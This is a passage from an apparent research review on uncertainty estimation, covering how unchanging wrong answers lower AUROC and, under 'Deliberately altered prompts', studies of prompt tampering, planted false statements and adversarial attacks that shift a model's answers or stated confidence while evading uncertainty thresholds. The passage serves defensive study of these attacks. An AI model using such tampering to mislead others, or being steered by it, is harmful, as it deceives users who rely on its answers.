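Such errors can do more damage to AUROC than random guessing would. Let *h* be the share of wrong answers that never change, *A* the AUROC for the other wrong answers, and *t* the share of right answers that never change. An unchanging wrong answer ties with the unchanging right answers and ranks below all the rest, so:

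AUROC = (1 − h) × A + h × t/2

With A = 0.9 and t = 0.5, the AUROC is 0.90 if there are no unchanging errors, 0.77 if they make up a fifth of all errors, and 0.64 if they make up two fifths. At three fifths it is 0.51, about the same as guessing, even though the score still works well on the errors that vary.

The sampling method can add to the problem. Lau and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.92, that token alone passes the 90% cutoff, so it appears in all fifty samples. Semantic entropy is then zero, although the model assigned 8% to other answers. UMPIRE's score still reflects a little of this uncertainty because it uses the model's original probabilities.

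People who write questions to fool a model may find many errors of this kind. In the television example, two of the three models that Sheng and colleagues show gave the same wrong brand, and all three gave the same wrong answer when asked whether someone else took the picture. Errors shared by several models probably come from common tendencies rather than chance, as with a language prior on a counterfactual picture. But agreement between models doesn't prove that each would repeat its answer across samples. If unchanging errors were far more common on AdVQA than on OKVQA, UMPIRE would probably rank answers worse on AdVQA, but it ranks them slightly better.

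Detecting these errors requires evidence beyond repeated answers to the same input. Khan and Fu show several confident wrong answers from BLIP that changed when the question was varied, so varying the question can expose some of them. A second model or a trustworthy document may expose others.

### Deliberately altered prompts

Attackers can also tamper with a prompt before it reaches the model. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) tested whether uncertainty reveals this tampering. They took factual questions that seven models, including GPT-4o, had answered correctly, and asked the models again after tampering with the prompts in one of three ways. On average, the three kinds of tampering made 55%, 43% and 26% of the answers wrong.

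Answers that became wrong were more uncertain than those that stayed right. Fastowski and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise tampering from three simple uncertainty scores. Classifiers built for one kind of tampering had average AUROCs of 0.95, 0.87 and 0.89, but a general classifier for all three kinds reached only 0.59. The 0.59 is the most relevant figure because a user seldom knows which kind of attack to expect. All the untampered answers in the test were right, so a classifier could do well by detecting wrong answers rather than tampering, as Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge. Even the higher figures may therefore be too favourable.

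The kind of tampering that caused the most errors always raised average uncertainty, but planted false statements often barely changed it. With Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, false statements made 69% of the previously right answers to one set of questions wrong, while average token entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26. False documents in retrieval can also leave a model less uncertain. An uncertainty threshold set on ordinary questions would miss many of these errors, even if the wrong answers still have somewhat higher scores than the right ones under the same attack.

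Adversarial attacks can also change a model's stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on general, medical and legal questions. Their attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% and changed up to 100% of the answers that had been correct. Most of the defences they tried either didn't help or made the problem worse.

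The typical effect is smaller than the maximum figures suggest. On average across models, prompts and question sets, one attack lowered confidence by 5.8 percentage points and changed 22% of the right answers, while another lowered it by 7.6 points and changed 42%. Some of the highest percentages also seem to come from very few questions. When Llama-3-8B had to reason step by step on one of the sets, the share of right answers that each of the four attacks changed was a multiple of one seventh. This suggests that the model had only seven right answers, or a small multiple of seven, with that prompt before the attacks.

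Confidence should fall when an altered prompt turns a right answer into a wrong one. A fall is a fault if the answer stays right, because the user may then reject it needlessly. An answer that changes while confidence stays high is more dangerous. On medical questions, one attack changed 24% of GPT-3.5-turbo's right answers, but the model's average stated confidence fell only from 96.6% to 94.8%.

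An attacker can also alter a model's uncertainty without changing its answers, as Zeng, Jin and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions in *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024). Accuracy would not reveal this interference, so a developer who wants to detect it has to monitor the model's uncertainty scores on questions with known answers.
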